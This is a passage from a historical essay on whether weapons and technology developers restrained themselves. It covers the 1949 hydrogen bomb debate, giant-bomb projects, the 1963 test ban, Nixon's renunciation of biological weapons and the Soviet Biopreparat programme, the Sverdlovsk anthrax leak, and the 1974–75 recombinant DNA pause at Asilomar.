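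Fermi and Rabi wrote separately and used stronger moral language. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to say publicly that it was wrong to begin developing it. They linked this statement to an invitation to other countries to pledge not to build one. They argued that the pledge might work even without inspectors, because a country would have to test the weapon and others could probably detect the test. This was realistic, since American aircraft had just discovered the Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust. The pledge also avoided the problem that had defeated the Baruch Plan, because no country would have had to open its territory to inspectors.

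Critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical difficulties to disguise a moral objection. The physicist Herbert York, who directed the weapons laboratory that Teller and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence helped found at Livermore in 1952, rejected this. He pointed out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee had advised against the weapon despite giving a determined effort a better than even chance of producing it within five years.

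Oppenheimer was less clear about his opposition to the hydrogen bomb at his 1954 security hearing, when his career depended on the answer. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that he first denied that his opposition had been unqualified and permanent. His questioner then read him the majority's 1949 statement that a super bomb should never be produced, and Oppenheimer conceded that they had opposed the programme itself, not just a rushed version of it. The 1949 document is the better evidence, and it shows that developers who knew the danger opposed the weapon because of it.

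### The case for going ahead

Teller and Lawrence had a powerful ally in Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners. They and their supporters argued that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb sooner or later, and that if the United States refused to, it would be choosing to become a second-class power, or even surrendering. They saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other. Strauss wrote to Truman that a government of atheists was unlikely to be dissuaded by moral objections. Teller had held a similar view since 1945, when he told Fermi that if such a weapon was possible at all, Americans could delay it by only a few years.

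The committee thought atomic bombs would be enough to deter an enemy who had hydrogen bombs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, and told the president that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. The two sides also disagreed about what would influence Moscow. The committee's majority hoped to change the climate of opinion by example, while Strauss thought an example would have no effect.

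Most of the commissioners sided with the committee, but the Atomic Energy Commission left the decision to Truman, telling him in its report (in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*) that the question could not be "finally resolved within the Commission". He appointed Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, to advise him. They met him for a few minutes on 31 January 1950. According to an official who was there, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case the United States had no choice. He announced the same day that work would continue on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

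The advisers, like the Franck committee in 1945, had asked the government to give up a weapon. They had much better access than the committee, and President Truman had read or at least heard their arguments. He still treated the mere possibility of a Soviet hydrogen bomb as sufficient reason to hurry.

### What changed the scientists' minds

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British team, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union a week before Truman's announcement, and his arrest became public a few days after it. Fuchs had attended a secret conference on the Super in 1946, so many officials assumed that the Russians had a head start. The news probably came too late to affect Truman's decision, but it strengthened the military's demand for an all-out effort. In March, Truman told the Commission to plan for production.

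After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, several opponents of the hydrogen bomb started working on it. Fermi, who had called the weapon evil the previous October, spent part of that summer at Los Alamos helping to calculate whether its fuel would burn.

Calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that Teller's hydrogen bomb design needed far more tritium than Teller had estimated. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) records that in August it was still impossible to say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible. The main open question was whether a cylinder of deuterium lit at one end would keep burning along its length.

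In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a way around the problem. Their design placed the fission bomb and the fusion fuel separately inside one casing, so that radiation from the fission explosion would compress the fuel before it ignited. Compressed fuel burns much more readily. A small fission bomb could set off a fusion explosion of almost any size.

Oppenheimer said at his hearing that the hydrogen bomb programme of 1949 had been "a tortured thing", so one could argue against wanting the bomb even if it worked. The 1951 design, however, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". Another line from the hearing, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", was his explanation of what had happened with the atomic bomb, though people often quote it as if it were about the hydrogen bomb.

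Oppenheimer's remark is hard to reconcile with the committee's moral case in 1949, which did not depend on the quality of the design. If the bomb was a potential weapon of genocide, a better design should have worried the members more. Oppenheimer may have been trying to sound cooperative to the board judging him. But he and several colleagues did stop resisting the programme after 1951, which suggests that opposing the Super had been easier while it seemed unlikely to work soon. They also had a more respectable reason to stop, since Soviet physicists could think of the same design that two Americans had found.

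In 1952 Vannevar Bush urged the State Department to postpone the first full test of a hydrogen bomb and offer the Soviet Union an agreement not to test such weapons, much as Fermi and Rabi had suggested. The test, code-named Mike, went ahead on 1 November and released about 10 megatons, roughly a thousand times the energy of the first atomic bombs.

### Hans Bethe's refusal and return

Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, and in October 1949 Teller asked him to come back and work on the Super. Bethe considered it and talked it over with two friends, the physicists Victor Weisskopf and George Placzek. They concluded that even if the United States won a war fought with hydrogen bombs, they would not want to preserve the world that was left, and Bethe turned Teller down. After Truman's announcement, he joined eleven other physicists in a public statement asking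 the United States to promise never to use the bomb first.

Bethe returned to Los Alamos as a consultant after the Korean War began. He said later that he had hoped to prove the bomb impossible, which would have protected everyone. He also reasoned that somebody else would do the work if he didn't, and that from inside he might still be able to argue for disarmament. York credits him with proposing King, a big fission bomb, as a substitute for the Super, though it ended up as a backup. Once Ulam and Teller had their design, Bethe could no longer hope that the bomb was impossible. He spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos working on the theory behind the Mike test. Decades later he said that his choice had seemed logical at the time, but that he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.

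Bethe stopped working on the hydrogen bomb because of its danger, then resumed in well under a year. He still held the same view of what the weapon would do, but he had come to believe that his refusal hadn't slowed its development. He was probably right, because nobody had a workable design while he was away.

### What would waiting have cost?

The Soviet Union had started work on hydrogen bombs before Truman decided. In 1948 Fuchs gave his Soviet contact a description of American ideas for the Super, and that June the Soviet government assigned a group of physicists in Moscow, including Andrei Sakharov, to study hydrogen bombs. In February 1950, within a month of Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered its laboratories to build one. On 12 August 1953 it tested Sakharov's first design, which used a large amount of fission fuel to burn a fairly small amount of fusion fuel. The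 bomb yielded about 400 kilotons, somewhat less than King. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb comparable to the American ones in November 1955.

York used these dates to estimate what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and that the United States would have started its own crash programme as soon as it detected the 1953 test.

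| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

Even in the worst case, the two countries would have held their first tests within months of each other. York thought such a small gap would have mattered little, because turning a prototype into a large arsenal takes years and the United States had more factories. It would also have had King and a large stock of ordinary atomic bombs in the meantime. In the best case, the delay would have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and they might have agreed not to build the weapon. York gave this much less than an even chance but considered it worth the risk.

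He expected a longer Soviet delay in the more probable case because Mike had shown that a much better design existed, and its fallout might have contained clues to how it worked. The fallout argument now looks weak. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after the test to look for traces, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain. The other argument holds up better, since Soviet physicists settled on their own version of the two-part design in the spring of 1954, after two series of American tests had shown what was possible.

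The most important testimony against the committee's position comes from Sakharov, who later campaigned against nuclear testing. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have dissuaded them from developing it. He believed they would have seen an American halt as either a cunning trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have continued in either case.

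His judgement is strong evidence against the majority's hope of leading by example. It weakens York's argument much less, because York had already assumed that the Soviet Union would continue its own work. If both men are right, American restraint would not have persuaded Stalin, but it would still have delayed the world's first full hydrogen bomb by about three years.

The weakest part of York's estimate is his assumption that the United States would have waited until August 1953. The Korean War began less than five months after Truman's decision, and Bethe returned to Los Alamos because of it. If Truman had renounced the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, he would have faced enormous pressure to reverse himself that summer, and the delay might have been only a few months.

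## Nuclear and biological weapons given up or limited, 1955–1992

The hydrogen bomb design of 1951 had no obvious limit on its power, because designers could use each fusion stage to set off a bigger one. Yet neither superpower deployed a bomb larger than about 25 megatons. In the following decades the two governments abandoned several other types of nuclear weapon and stopped testing in the open air, and the United States gave up biological weapons altogether. A few of the people who built these weapons helped to limit them, but others pressed for more weapons.

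### The giant bombs

In July 1954 Edward Teller told the General Advisory Committee, which had advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, about two weapons that his Livermore laboratory was designing. Gnomon would release 1,000 megatons and trigger Sundial, which would release 10,000 megatons, about 670,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) cites a 1963 estimate that a bomb of Sundial's size, exploded 45 kilometres up, could start fires across an area the size of France.

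*In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes the committee's minutes. One member was shocked and objected that the bomb "would contaminate the earth". Isidor Rabi, by then the chairman, called the talk about the bomb an "advertising stunt". But Livermore kept working on Gnomon and planned to test a prototype in 1956. The test never took place. Historians can't say exactly why, because the surviving reports are still almost entirely secret.

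The most likely reason is that nobody could have used the weapon. A bomb's weight rises roughly in proportion to its yield, and a 1961 American estimate put a 100-megaton bomb at about 30,000 pounds. At that rate Sundial would have weighed some 3 million pounds, more than sixty times what a B-52 bomber could carry. Members of the committee saw a danger to the whole world, but Teller, not the committee, was designing the bomb. A former colleague told Wellerstein that he didn't doubt Teller was serious about it, at least until something else caught Teller's enthusiasm.

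Bombs of 50 or 100 megatons were more practical, and the US Air Force wanted one. In 1957 its Strategic Air Command made a 60-megaton bomb its top priority. Thomas Murray, one of the atomic energy commissioners, asked President Eisenhower whether such a weapon was consistent with moral law. Eisenhower ordered a study. The officials who conducted it saw no moral difference between large bombs and other weapons of mass destruction, and they advised against the bomb mainly because it would bring bad publicity. The Air Force also considered a 1,000-megaton weapon and judged it feasible but undesirable, partly because its lethal radioactivity might spread beyond the enemy's borders.

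Military planners had a further reason to prefer smaller bombs. The area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its energy, so several smaller bombs destroy more than one giant bomb of the same total yield, and they are easier to deliver. Wellerstein therefore doubts that neither side deployed giant bombs because of horror at their power. In 1960 the US stockpile held about 20,000 megatons, twice the yield of Sundial, spread across thousands of weapons.

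### The Soviet test of 1961

The Soviet Union did build a giant bomb. Its first attempt, of perhaps 20 to 30 megatons, was ready in the autumn of 1956, but officials postponed the test because the scientists could not reliably predict how far the blast and fallout would travel. The minister behind the project died that December. In 1958 the government decided to dismantle the bomb, and only its enormous casing survived.

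In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that he intended to resume nuclear testing after a pause of nearly three years. Andrei Sakharov objected that more tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev told him angrily to leave politics to politicians. Someone at the meeting then proposed a 100-megaton bomb. Khrushchev seized on the idea, and Sakharov ran the project.

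Sakharov had worried about fallout for years. In 1958 he had calculated that even a "clean" bomb, one that got nearly all its energy from fusion, would cause about 6,600 early deaths per megaton over the next 8,000 years, because its neutrons would make radioactive carbon in the atmosphere. An ordinary hydrogen bomb is worse because at least half its energy comes from a last stage in which neutrons from the fusion split uranium-238, leaving large amounts of radioactive debris. Sakharov replaced that uranium with lead, which halved the yield to 50 megatons and reduced the share that came from fission to about 3 per cent. According to Wellerstein, the bomb at full strength would have released about half as much fission debris as all the nuclear tests held before the pause.

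This is one of the few cases so far that passes all four tests. Sakharov had written down the danger beforehand, the Soviet Union gave up a 100-megaton explosion, and fear of fallout best explains the use of lead. Nobody else exploded a 100-megaton bomb, so the reduction was real. But the Soviet Union lost little by this, because Khrushchev still got the largest nuclear explosion in history on 30 October 1961 and could still tell the world that he had a bomb twice as big.

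Sakharov wanted "an absolute record" in the hope that this series of atmospheric tests would be the last, but high-yield Soviet testing continued for another year. The test also revived American interest in giant bombs. Officials in Washington publicly dismissed the Soviet bomb as useless, while scientists at Livermore wrote that weapons of 50 to 1,000 megatons deserved another look. One scientist at the Sandia laboratory drily told his colleagues that the Soviet test had made some Americans think "there must be a good application for these things that has escaped our attention".

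### Pluto, radioactive dust and abandoned national programmes

From 1957, American engineers at Livermore worked on Project Pluto, a reactor to power a cruise missile that would fly just above the ground at about three times the speed of sound. The reactor would heat air drawn in at the front and force it out of the back, so the missile could fly very long distances and drop hydrogen bombs along the way. The reactor had almost no shielding, to save weight. A full-scale engine ran successfully on a stand in Nevada for about five minutes in May 1964, and the Pentagon cancelled the project that July.

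Matthijs Maas's Verfassungsblog essay includes nuclear-powered cruise missiles among the weapons that the United States gave up over risk and treaty commitments. Risk was certainly a factor in the end of Project Pluto, the American effort to build such a missile. Nobody had found a safe place to fly its unshielded reactor, and the missile would have passed over American allies on its way to the Soviet Union. Its designers knew about the radiation and wanted to continue. But by 1964 the United States had ballistic missiles that could reach the same targets in half an hour and that nobody could shoot down. Pluto probably ended mainly because it had become an expensive way to do a job that other weapons already did.

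*Radiological weapons* spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. During the Second World War American scientists considered poisoning German food in this way, and the US Army tested radioactive munitions in Utah from 1949. The most suitable materials decay within weeks or months, so an army would have to keep replacing its stock, and making them takes up reactor capacity that could be used for plutonium. The materials also endanger the people who load and carry them. Once hydrogen bombs could produce fallout as a by-product, there was little reason to accept these problems. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped the idea. The developers recognised a danger, mostly to their own side's crews, but it mattered less than the weapons' impracticality.

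Most countries that started or considered a nuclear weapons programme gave it up. Maas puts the total at between 31 and 38. Sweden had the reactors and the physicists to build a bomb but decided against it in the 1960s. The bomb would have taken money from the rest of its armed forces, the governing party was divided, and many Swedes thought it would make their country a target. South Korea and Taiwan stopped largely because of pressure from the United States, which protected them. South Africa is the only country to have built its own bombs and then dismantled all of them. It had six by the end of the 1980s. Cuban troops were then leaving Angola, and the South African government wanted to end the country's isolation and probably didn't want a black majority government to inherit the bombs.

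The scientists' fear was not the main reason in any of these four countries. Developers came closest to refusing in West Germany in April 1957, when eighteen leading nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn, Max Born, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, declared that they would take no part in making, testing or using atomic weapons. Unlike the claims made at Farm Hall, their declaration was a public commitment about the future. But West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, so the work they refused was already prohibited.

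### The moratorium and the treaty of 1963

Fallout became a public issue after the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, which contaminated inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The chemist Linus Pauling argued that fallout from continued testing would cause birth defects and cancer around the world. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition in which more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries called for an international agreement to end nuclear tests. Few of them worked on weapons, so the petition is better evidence of what scientists in general feared than of developers restraining themselves. But the petition made it harder for governments to claim that only uninformed people were worried.

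Governments also needed to know whether they could detect cheating. Aircraft could detect explosions in the atmosphere, as they had in 1949, but an underground explosion produces much the same record as an earthquake on a distant *seismograph*, an instrument that records ground movement. Seismologists had a way to tell them apart by the direction of the first movement. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement to reach each station should be a push. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and some stations record a push first and others a pull. The method works only if the first movement is strong enough to stand out from background noise.

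In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed that about 180 monitoring posts could identify most nuclear explosions down to roughly 5 kilotons. The next day Eisenhower offered to suspend testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each hurried through a large series of tests before the moratorium began that autumn, which made the pause much easier to accept.

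The scientific agreement soon weakened. Data from American underground tests that October showed the seismic signals were smaller than the experts had assumed, so monitors would confuse more earthquakes with bombs. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that a country could hide a test by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity, which could reduce the signal by a factor of as much as 300. Teller used such arguments against a ban. Digging the cavity would have been extremely difficult, but the possibility strengthened the American demand for inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow regarded as spying. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviets were offering two or three.

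The moratorium had ended by then. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. The United States resumed underground testing later that month. The moratorium had stopped both countries from testing new warhead designs for nearly three years, though both had kept adding to their stockpiles. This was a real delay, but Khrushchev ended it when he wanted to look strong over Berlin, and his weapons scientists had to supply the bombs.

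The treaty of August 1963 avoided the dispute over inspection by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1959 Eisenhower had suggested a ban on atmospheric tests. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that in 1962 a colleague reminded him of the idea of exempting underground tests, and that he took it to the minister in charge of the Soviet weapons programme. He was proud of this, though it is hard to know how much he influenced Khrushchev, who had also just been through the Cuban missile crisis.

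The partial test ban limited the size of bombs. No underground shaft could contain a 50-megaton explosion, whose fireball has a radius of about 3 miles, so the United States had to choose between the treaty and testing giant bombs. In March 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, approved a formal requirement for a very large bomb that a B-52 could carry. A few months later he told Congress that the United States had "no great interest" in such weapons. According to Wellerstein, the Defense Department still privately thought they were much better for destroying deep bunkers. The laboratories kept test casings ready for years in case the Soviet Union broke the treaty, which it never did.

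The treaty reduced fallout far more than it slowed the arms race. Both superpowers went on to conduct more tests underground than they had conducted before 1963. France and China did not sign, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Pauling and Sakharov had mainly wanted to stop the fallout, so by their own standard the treaty achieved a good deal.

### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

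On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) calls this "a highly unusual and unanticipated development". The programme was a quarter of a century old and had made weapons from anthrax and other diseases. Secret field trials had shown that these weapons could kill on a huge scale. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Much of Fort Detrick, the programme's main laboratory, became a cancer research centre, though the Army kept a defensive programme there.

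Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, had been arguing since the early 1960s that the United States should give up biological weapons. As a government consultant in 1963, he visited Fort Detrick and asked why the United States wanted them. An officer told him that they were much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that this was a reason not to develop them, because a country that already had nuclear weapons gained little from a cheap way of killing millions, while poorer enemies who copied it could gain a great deal.

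Meselson tried to persuade both scientists and officials. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), he encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare. He also knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard, and they discussed the subject after meeting by chance at an airport. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a 13-page paper on the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of gas and germ weapons, that circulated privately in September 1969, during the government's review. When Nixon's announcement left it unclear whether the military could keep *toxins*, poisons that living things produce, another private paper argued for giving those up too, and Nixon did so in February 1970. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits that decision to Meselson alone,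 which is probably too generous, since the claim comes from the introduction to an interview with him. But he clearly mattered more than Szilard and Franck had in 1945. He had an old colleague in the White House, and he was asking for a concession the government could easily make.

The United States could give up its biological weapons because many officials doubted that the weapons were useful. Germs take days to make people ill, depend on the wind, and may spread to the attacker's own troops. Nixon also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that if anyone used germs on Americans, "we'll nuke 'em". The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred to keep some ability to retaliate in kind, but the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to end the programme.

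The trials had gone well, so doubts about the weapons' usefulness don't fully explain Nixon's decision to renounce them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* finds it plausible that American planners feared biological weapons would become a "poor man's atomic bomb" for hostile countries. On this account, the renunciation was partly a misleading signal that such weapons weren't worth having. Politics also contributed, as the United States was under heavy criticism for spraying herbicides in Vietnam, and an accident with nerve agent had killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968.

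Nixon's decision passes the second test because the United States gave up a working weapon, probably in large part because of the danger that other countries would copy it. The decision is weaker evidence that developers' own awareness of danger led to restraint, since Meselson studied DNA and didn't build weapons, and several scientists at Fort Detrick were dismayed to see their life's work end. Its effect on the world's supply of biological weapons depends on what the Soviet Union did next.

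### A treaty without inspectors

Britain, which had also ended its programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons, separate from the slower talks on chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, countries promised not to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins for hostile use. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction.

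The treaty provided no inspectors and required no reports on laboratories. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Countries could keep dangerous germs for defensive or peaceful purposes, in whatever amounts those purposes justified. American officials accepted these gaps partly because inspection would have been hard, since a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines uses much of the same equipment as one that grows them for weapons. The officials also thought a country that cheated would gain little, because they had just decided that the weapons weren't worth keeping.

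Soviet leaders drew nearly the opposite conclusion. At about the time of Nixon's decision, they chose to build a large new programme based on the latest biotechnology (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*). Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent Soviet biochemist, is usually credited with persuading them that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Weapons work would also bring money to a field that Stalin's government had badly damaged. When Berg and his colleagues asked biologists to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974, Soviet officials were setting up an organisation to use the same techniques for weapons.

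The Soviet organisation Biopreparat looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, says its purpose was to run a secret programme, code-named Ferment, to create disease strains that had never existed in nature. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, nearly 50 institutes and production plants worked on biological weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military facilities. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, count 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff in all.

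Kanatjan Alibekov, who became Biopreparat's first deputy chief, defected in 1992. Under the name Ken Alibek, he later wrote in *Biohazard* that the Soviet Union had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. He is a valuable witness because he helped to run the programme, but outsiders have never confirmed those amounts.

### What Soviet scientists believed about the Americans

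Alibekov and other Soviet weapons scientists later said they had assumed that the United States was cheating too. American intelligence had encouraged this belief. Around the time of Nixon's decision, a Soviet general secretly working for the Americans, along with other agents, fed Moscow false reports of a hidden American programme. Such deceptions were usually meant to make the Soviet Union waste money. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this one "a horrendous mistake". They think it may have reinforced the Soviets' existing belief that the American programme had never ended. They also suggested that it may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

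Their caution is sensible, because much of the evidence comes from interviews with former weapons scientists, who have an obvious reason to say they thought they were only keeping up with the Americans. The belief also can't explain the whole programme. Soviet leaders could have demanded inspections if American cheating was their main worry, and they had other reasons to want the new weapons. But the belief was probably sincere in many cases. Alibekov said he gave it up only in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found no sign of a hidden programme.

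### The Sverdlovsk release

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, but American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States to present the official account, that 64 people had died after eating infected meat. Meselson and several colleagues met them and found their case plausible but thought it needed more evidence.

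Meselson's team got into Sverdlovsk in 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers worked from a government compensation list, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with the families of the dead. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identifies 66 people who died and 11 who survived. The researchers could map where 66 of these 77 patients had been during the day in the first week of April, and 60 of them had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

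Weather records and the movements of several victims date the release to Monday 2 April. These victims lived and worked elsewhere but had attended a military reserve course beside Compound 19 that began that day. Between then and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the line of deaths only on that Monday. Contaminated meat would not have killed people in a straight line downwind of a laboratory, so an airborne release was by far the best explanation. Alibekov made two further claims in an interview with PBS Frontline, though both are much weaker evidence than the map. He said that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system, and that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city.

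Boris Yeltsin was the chief Communist Party official in the Sverdlovsk region during the 1979 anthrax outbreak there. In May 1992, as president of Russia, he said the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". The chairman of his own disarmament committee soon expressed doubt about this. That year Yeltsin also acknowledged the Soviet Union's offensive biological weapons programme, ordered an end to it, and agreed with the United States and Britain on visits to suspected sites. Inspectors never got full access to the military laboratories.

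After the accident, Soviet officials knew what a small leak could do to their own citizens, but they hid the cause and continued the programme for another decade.

### What each side could see

Both superpowers could detect large nuclear tests almost at once. The explosion of October 1961 disrupted radio for 40 minutes, and sampling aircraft could collect debris from tests in the atmosphere. Seismographs were less reliable for small underground explosions, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. Because the treaty banned roughly the tests that both governments could detect, neither had to trust the other very much.

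The American and Soviet governments could not see each other's biological work, and each misjudged it. Many in Moscow believed that the American programme was still running after it had ended. Western governments were suspicious about Sverdlovsk, but they didn't learn the scale of the Soviet programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but the visits settled little. The experts left very suspicious, while their hosts insisted that the work was defensive.

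Detection helped rivals keep promises they had already made, but it can't explain why anyone chose restraint in the first place. The United States gave up biological weapons without knowing what the Soviet Union was doing, because Nixon thought he could do without them regardless. Khrushchev ended the test moratorium even though other countries could see the tests. If the Soviet Union had exploded a large bomb in the atmosphere after the 1963 test ban, the United States could have detected it and prepared its own tests within months. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades, and the United States had no proof to show anyone and no tests of its own to resume.

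## The pause on recombinant DNA, 1971–1982

In 1974, a group of American molecular biologists asked their field to put off some gene-splicing experiments because they feared creating a new disease by accident. Their halt of 1974–75 is probably the best-known case of developers restraining themselves.

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources. One enzyme, EcoRI, cuts DNA at a particular short sequence and leaves a short loose strand at each cut end. Any two of these ends will stick together, whichever organisms they came from, and a second enzyme seals the join. To copy a gene, a scientist can attach it to a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. As the bacterium divides, its descendants inherit the gene.

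### Berg's monkey virus

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to study how genes work in mammals. He planned to use SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents. As Berg later explained, the virus can insert its DNA into the chromosomes of cells it infects, so any foreign gene attached to it should go in too. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*, which would make copies for her to study.

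Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that Mertz's teacher, Robert Pollack, was alarmed when she mentioned this plan at a summer course in June 1971. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and he feared that escaped bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes might spread from person to person and cause cancer. Pollack contacted Berg and insisted that he stop the experiment.

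Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted colleagues and suspended the work that winter. In October, David Jackson, a researcher in his laboratory, had joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid in a test tube, making the first molecule to combine DNA from two unrelated species. Nobody in the laboratory put the molecule into a living cell.

Mertz also had doubts. She had taken a course at MIT that discussed who should control genetic engineering, and she thought society should decide whether a discovery was worth having. In 1972 she found that EcoRI made it easy to join DNA, and she used it to make more of the SV40 hybrids. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had put them into bacteria, she said she had sterilised them instead. She later stopped working with recombinant DNA.

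The worry about escape was reasonable. In 1973 Berg had his staff's blood tested, and everyone had antibodies to SV40, so the virus had already got into the people working with it. None had become ill.

Berg's group missed a famous discovery because it held back. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used the EcoRI method to join two plasmids and copy them in *E. coli*. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then worked with them to copy frog DNA in bacteria. Berg learned of this only afterwards and was upset that his group had lost its lead. Berg and Mertz's restraint did not delay gene copying, but it probably helps explain why the first genes copied this way came from bacteria and frogs rather than a tumour virus.

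### The letter of July 1974

Boyer announced the plasmid result in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids. The method looked simple, and some of the younger scientists raised questions about where it might lead. The participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, and the two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote a public letter warning that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. The Academy then asked Berg to lead a committee, which met at MIT in April 1974.

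The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, named two types of experiment to put off. One was giving bacteria an antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make a toxin, that they did not already have. The other was essentially Mertz's plan, joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee urged caution with animal DNA in general, because much of it contains sequences also found in tumour viruses, but did not ask scientists to put off that work.

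The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. It admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Many scientists protested the halt, and nobody had the power to enforce it. Yet it was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. The claim is still believable because the field was small and its members followed one another's work closely.

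Berg's committee had several advantages over Szilard, who had failed to get a comparable agreement on fission papers in 1939. It included some of the most famous people in the field, such as James Watson, and it published its request openly. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) adds that the committee kept its list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it. The committee also asked every laboratory to stop at the same time, so those that complied had less reason to fear losing to those that didn't. Above all, the biologists weren't afraid that a wartime enemy would finish first.

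### What the Asilomar meeting decided

On 24 February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the halt. Most were scientists, but Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, counts 16 journalists among them. They had very little evidence about how long laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory, or whether foreign DNA would help or hinder the bacteria.

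*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended letting most of the work proceed behind two kinds of barrier. *Physical containment* keeps organisms inside the laboratory. *Biological containment* means using bacteria too weak to survive outside it, for example because they depend on nutrients they would not find there. The plasmids or viruses that carry the new genes should also be unable to spread to other hosts. If someone spilled a flask, the bacteria should die without passing on the foreign genes.

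The strength of the barriers had to match the estimated risk, on a scale with four levels:

| Level | Intended for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists could assess and expected to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms unlikely to cause more disease or behave differently in nature | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that creates spray |
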